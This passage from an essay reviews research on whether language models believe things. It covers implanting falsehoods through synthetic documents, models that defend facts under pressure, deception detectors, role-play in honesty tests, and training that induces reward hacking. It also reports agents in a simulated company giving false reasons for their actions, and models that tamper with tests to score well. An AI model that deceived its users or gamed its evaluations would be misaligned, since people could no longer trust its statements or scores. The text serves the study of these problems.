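- explain the safety rules for a commercial bakery kitchen
- estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast its ovens wear out

Models with the system prompt and models trained on the documents usually relied on the falsehood in such tasks, while models with edited weights seldom did. One model was trained on documents saying that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square, and this affected even its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. We would expect a belief to influence answers to other questions in this way.

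The experimenters then put the models under pressure in three ways. They told a model that it had just been trained on something false and asked it to reason from first principles, they asked it to find the mistakes in a text that contained the falsehood, and they had a second model argue against it for four turns. Models given the falsehood only in a system prompt often gave it up, while those trained on documents mostly kept it, and some tried to persuade the other model. When a model was made to reason for longer, it still changed its mind while reasoning in only 10 per cent of cases or fewer.

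Slocum and colleagues also used truth probes on the models' internal states. An ordinary probe classed most of the falsehoods as true, whether they came from a system prompt or from documents. It did not detect the difference that four turns of argument had revealed, which supports the view that we can't interpret an inner state without watching behaviour.

A stricter test looked for any consistent difference between implanted falsehoods and truths. For this they put 20 falsehoods and 20 truths into one smaller model, and trained probes to tell true from false on subjects other than the one they were testing. The results depended heavily on how plausible the falsehood was:

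| Kind of falsehood | Example | Survives challenges? | Does the stricter probe detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's original training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Usually | No |
| Event before the data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Usually | In 2 cases out of 5 |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Usually | Yes |
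| Obvious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often not | Yes |

A detectable difference does not necessarily mean that the model disbelieves the statement. The invented documents contained an unusually large number of words expressing surprise, and the probe seems to have relied partly on how normal a statement sounded. For the same reason, a model would often name its implanted belief when asked whether it had any surprising beliefs.

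The model that learned the wrong law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, yet identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text. This is similar to the rat that works for sugar water and then won't drink it. What the model learned in training guided some of its behaviour but not the rest, so neither "it believes the law" nor "it doesn't" describes it well.

### Documents that say they are false

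The more probable a model considered a falsehood before training, the more firmly it believed it afterwards. This initial probability explained about 60 per cent of the variation on most of the tests. Similarly, a sensible person would need more evidence to believe in a new law of gravity than to believe that a golfer had changed plans.

In other ways the models treated the evidence very badly. Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents to cite respected institutions, invented ones or none at all, and the change made no difference to how well the models learned the falsehoods. They then put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The models learned the falsehoods just as well, except for the obvious errors. When asked directly, a model easily recognised that such a document was untrustworthy, but it didn't use this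 ability while learning.

Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Negation Neglect*, found the same effect in every model they tested. Labelling a claim as fiction didn't prevent the models from learning it as fact. One claim was that the singer Ed Sheeran had won the 100 metres gold medal. According to *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, a news report on the research, models trained on documents that denied this still expected Sheeran to win "by a massive margin" against a user who runs the distance in 12 seconds. When the documents also named the real winner, the average rate of belief across six such claims fell only to 39.9 per cent.

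Mayne and colleagues suggest that training favours representing a claim as true. A model can learn the claim together with its denial, but this solution is unstable and further training tends to undo it. In an online discussion of *Negation Neglect*, one reader denied that people do the same, since nobody finishes the paper thinking that Sheeran has an Olympic medal. That seems right as a general rule, though someone who blames the ferry for their nausea and still can't face the drink is a little like the model. That person still says the drink is harmless, whereas the model's statements are wrong along with the rest of its behaviour.

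Suppose developers used the same method to teach a model something true. The model would have a true belief, but the method works equally well for falsehoods, even with warnings attached. By Ramsey's standard of a reliable process, the belief would hardly count as knowledge, unless we count the developers' care in choosing the documents as part of the process.

Slocum and colleagues found that one kind of warning did work. They trained a model on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend that certain false claims were true. When they removed the instruction, the model no longer acted as if it believed the claims. They think the training probably changed how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers. So two models can be trained on the same false statements thousands of times, and only the one trained without the instruction to pretend will go on to make them in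 its ordinary answers.

### Talking a model out of the shape of the Earth

If a model can maintain a falsehood through four turns of argument, we would expect it to maintain that the Earth is not flat. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tested whether models have core beliefs. A core belief is one that so many other beliefs depend on that a person will normally protect it even when they can't answer an argument against it. The study used five propositions: the Earth is not flat, the Moon landings happened, Madrid is the capital of Spain, evolution is true, and 2 + 2 = 4.

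They avoided giving any evidence against the propositions. Instead they tried four kinds of pressure, in conversations of up to 20 turns:

- telling the model that it only repeats its training data and so knows nothing
- asking it to trust the user as a friend or partner
- turning its earlier concessions against it
- pointing out the tricks it was using to avoid an answer

All eight models in the first group, available in October 2025, gave in, typically after three to eight turns. An appeal to friendship was often enough. Some of the eight successors that Sokol and colleagues tested in February 2026 resisted such appeals, spotted the contradictions and rejected the premises. The successors also gave in eventually, usually by admitting that they couldn't verify their own reasoning and then treating the particular fact as uncertain too.

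The standard for "giving way" was low. A model could meet it by suspending judgment, without asserting the falsehood, in just one of five conversations. Sokol and colleagues say they didn't measure how often models gave way and that they tested no people. A philosophy student might also admit, after an hour of such conversation, that nobody can really know the Earth is round, and still plan a flight on the assumption that it is.

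Another difficulty is that one of the scripted messages tells the model to state without caveats that the proposition is false, so a model that does so may just be following the instruction. Sokol and colleagues discouraged models from playing along and excluded answers that were explicitly hypothetical, but a model can play along without saying so. After conceding, GPT-4o described a Sun that circles above a flat Earth like a lamp on a ceiling. It may have adopted a new belief and drawn out its consequences, or just made up a story.

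A useful follow-up would be to give the model a task immediately after it concedes, such as calculating the shortest flight from Santiago to Sydney. If it calculated the route on a globe, it had conceded only in words. The results so far show that what these models say about even the plainest facts can depend on the conversation, which is a good reason not to rely on a single statement, but they don't show that the models had no firm beliefs to begin with.

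### Lying, playing a part or changing its mind

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) explain in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* why a model that says the Earth is flat isn't necessarily lying, even if it said the opposite ten minutes earlier. The three, all at Google DeepMind, were interested in programs that detect strategic deception, in which an AI system systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve some outcome. To check such a detector, we need examples correctly labelled as honest or deceptive. We can't label them without knowing what the model believes and wants, and they identify three ways of getting this wrong.

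We may mistake a reflex for an attempt to deceive. A model trained to give wrong answers to any user called Alice will reliably mislead her, but it may not be trying to influence what she believes. Smith and colleagues compare it with a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to fool its owner, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when the owner looks sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining works. We could test the model in a similar way by telling it that Alice already has the right answer in front of her. A model that was trying to mislead her would have reason to change its approach, whereas a reflex would produce another wrong answer.

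We may also mistake a performance for a sincere attempt to deceive. In MASK, a set of tests for honesty in language models, one scenario casts the model as a Secret Service agent guarding documents under the White House. After a breach, the President asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that they were, which MASK would count as dishonest. But it also described its own posture and the steadiness of its voice, as a novelist would. When Smith and colleagues showed Gemini such prompts and asked it to guess their author's job, it often said AI safety researcher. When they told it it could stop role-playing, it almost always went back to being Gemini. They add that asking a model whether a scene is realistic may itself lead it to detect that the scene isn't.

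Finally, a prompt may change what the model believes, so that a statement that looks like a lie is an honest mistake. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba, and Gemini then said that it was Qwen. Anyone who assumed that Gemini still knew its own name would call this a lie. Inviting it to stop role-playing had very little effect. It identified itself as Gemini only after long questioning with strong evidence, or prompts designed to override the instructions. When the system prompt instead said "pretend you are Qwen", Gemini stopped pretending as soon as the user allowed it to.

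One objection is that Gemini was only obeying its instructions. Smith and colleagues reply that, if so, it should have been equally stubborn about pretending. I don't find this wholly convincing, because a model told to be Qwen, but not to pretend, could treat an invitation to stop pretending as irrelevant. Still, their explanation fits other facts. The effect appeared only with plausible identities, and a model has little evidence about its own name apart from what its developers tell it. Similarly, invented documents worked best where the model knew least.

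### Why animals are easier

We usually know what an animal wants. Smith and colleagues mention the old joke about the four Fs (feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating), which gives a fair guess at the goal in most situations. From the goal and what the animal does, we can work out roughly what it believes. With a language model, we are often unsure of both the goal and the belief, so we have to infer both from behaviour alone.

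A model's beliefs also shift more easily with context than an animal's do. This undermines experiments that change one thing and observe what the subject does, because changing the description of the situation may alter the model's beliefs or lead it to play a role.

In a plain conversation, a model only makes statements. We catch a person lying when their actions contradict their words, but if a model contradicts itself, we have no actions to help us decide which statement to trust. Smith and colleagues are therefore more hopeful about agents that write programs or use tools. A chicken presents the opposite problem, since we see only its actions.

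### Which past counts

The chicken refuses the caterpillar on account of unpleasant experiences. For a bird we can ask whether a refusal is innate or learned, but Smith and colleagues remark that this distinction has no obvious counterpart in a model. Training shapes everything a model does, and no stage of training clearly corresponds to its genes. We could call all its behaviour reflexive or all of it learned. What we can do is ask which stage had which effect:

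| Stage | What the model receives | How long the effect lasts | Nearest counterpart in a chicken's life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | A huge amount of existing text | Into every conversation | Evolution, and growing up |
| Later training | Documents, example conversations or rewards that developers choose | Into every conversation | A foul caterpillar |
| Prompt | Whatever developers and users write this time | Until the conversation ends | What is in front of it now |

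Pretraining resembles evolution because it comes first and gives the model its ability to learn from later training. But it also teaches particular facts, such as the right temperature for baking a cake, and far more of them than any bird inherits.

In the work with invented documents, later training best matches the chicken's experience, because it is specific, comes after the model has acquired its general abilities, and leaves a lasting change. However, nothing unpleasant happens to a model trained on documents about hot ovens. It is like someone who has only heard about a caterpillar, and is further from the event than even the chick that watched another bird shake its head.

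Hearsay can affect what a model does. In preliminary work, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed whether Claude, Anthropic's model, tends to reward hack. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, for instance by tampering with a test instead of writing a program that passes it. The documents didn't demonstrate reward hacking, but training on them raised or lowered how often the models did it.

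Training by reward is closer to the chicken's experience of eating a caterpillar, because the model does something and the result changes what it does next. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) first trained models on documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable, and the models then spoke well of it. They next rewarded the models for doing it. Earlier research had found that this can make a model behave badly in many unrelated ways, as if it had learned that it was the sort of system that cheats. If the models had really taken reward hacking to be acceptable, learning to do it shouldn't have had this effect, but the effect was strong. In the same setting, an instruction during the rewarded training that reframed the hacking as acceptable prevented it.

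A belief should influence what its holder learns from new experience, and asking questions cannot test whether it does. The belief these models expressed did not influence their learning in the expected way. Jose and Stastny found that documents can steer later learning when they add a new association, but have unpredictable effects when they must override an old one.

Earlier training also affects what a model learns from later training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models can go through identical final training and end up with different values because they were previously trained on different documents about how they should behave. Garcia and Koelling's rats likewise learned what their inherited tendencies prepared them to learn, so the last experience alone doesn't explain the result.

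Training can give the prompt the role of an experience, even though the prompt looks like part of the present. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model to believe any fact placed inside a special tag in its prompt. They trained it on documents about thousands of falsehoods, and before each document they put a tag containing that document's falsehood. They then put new falsehoods in the tag and counted an answer as belief only if the model acted on the falsehood and never mentioned the tag or the prompt as its source.

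The original model passed 9 per cent of the time on simple questions. When it went along with a falsehood, it nearly always said where the falsehood came from. Training on 100 falsehoods raised the pass rate to 65 per cent, and training on 10,000 raised it to 86 per cent. In the trained model, words such as "false" and "wrong" also became much less prominent in a readout of its internal activity. When challenged, the trained model gave up its new beliefs more easily than a model gave up beliefs it had learned from documents of its own.

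Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for never mentioning the tag, and its score rose again. They warn that this makes the score harder to trust, because they had rewarded the behaviour they were using as evidence. We would have the same doubt about a chicken that we had rewarded for looking frightened of caterpillars.

That model has learned a method, much as a chick may inherit the method "avoid what tasted foul", and the prompt then supplies the particular lesson. So the stage that corresponds to the chicken's bad experience varies. Ramsey's phrase "on account of" refers to a cause, which we can look for by comparing two models that behave differently. If one gives 350°F and the other 450°F because their later training used different text, then the later training corresponds to the bad experience. If the two are copies of the same model and differ only in what their tags contain,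 the prompt corresponds to it.

The answer also affects what historical theories of content would imply. The model learned the words "cake" and "oven" in pretraining, from text by people who baked. A historical theory that considered only the latest training would miss this. Someone using such a theory might argue that the resulting state is about what documents say and not about cakes, because nothing in the invented documents depended on a real oven.

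### Whether to say that a model believes

Some researchers think it is premature to describe language models as believing, pretending or deceiving. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan, and people thought she had invented a phrase. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later reviewed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had unknowingly prompted the signs.

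Summerfield and colleagues, who worked at the UK AI Security Institute, object to describing AI systems' behaviour in mental terms when a simpler explanation would do, though they don't deny that these systems might scheme. In one study, models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use, and its researchers concluded that models often know when someone is testing them. But being able to sort transcripts doesn't show that a model knows when it is being tested, just as being able to sort photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes doesn't show that a program knows whether its own computer is indoors.

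They have particular doubts about the word "pretending", which occurs 137 times in one well-known report. Someone who pretends keeps their own identity while acting as someone else. A language model can take on any number of characters, but it may have no identity of its own to keep. They point out that we can't infer from an actor's convincing performance as a gangster what the actor believes or how the actor will behave at home.

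Smith and colleagues, by contrast, are interpretationists, and they defend talk of belief because it helps us predict what a model will do. Programmers rely on it all the time. A programmer may notice that a model "thinks" a project uses one software tool when it uses another, add a line to the prompt, and find that the trouble stops. Smith and colleagues also argue that we can't study strategic deception without mental terms, because nothing can set out to mislead unless it has beliefs. They accept that prediction won't always pick out one exact belief. If I say that I left my keycard at home, there may be no fact about whether I believe it is in the bedroom or in a coat pocket.

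The experiments on pretending seem to favour Smith and colleagues on this point. A model trained to pretend that a falsehood is true stops when the instruction is removed, while a model trained on plain documents continues to treat the falsehood as true. Gemini gives up the identity of Qwen when it has been told to pretend, and otherwise keeps it. In both cases "pretends" and "believes" predict different behaviour, so the distinction is useful even if the model has no deeper identity. But a single transcript wouldn't have shown which word to use. The experimenters had to compare the two conditions, as Summerfield and colleagues want researchers to do.

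Lucassen (2025) uses more cautious language in *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, writing that models have a collection of "belief-like behavioral tendencies" instead of crisp beliefs that we can easily check. This description fits the model with two opinions about gravity, though it would also fit many people's beliefs.

Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026), in *Trilemma*, try to assess AI agents' statements without appealing to intentions. In their simulated company, agents assign work on behalf of employees, two of whom have privately said that they won't work with a colleague who harassed them. When an agent tries to keep its employee away from that colleague, other agents press it for a reason. Of 135 agents that tried this, 107 gave false or misleading reasons, such as that their employee was especially well suited to a different task. Taraz and colleagues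 count a reason as false when it contradicts messages the agent has read, so they needn't decide whether the agent believed it. In their written reasoning, the agents often acknowledged the evidence against a claim but still concluded that it wasn't false.
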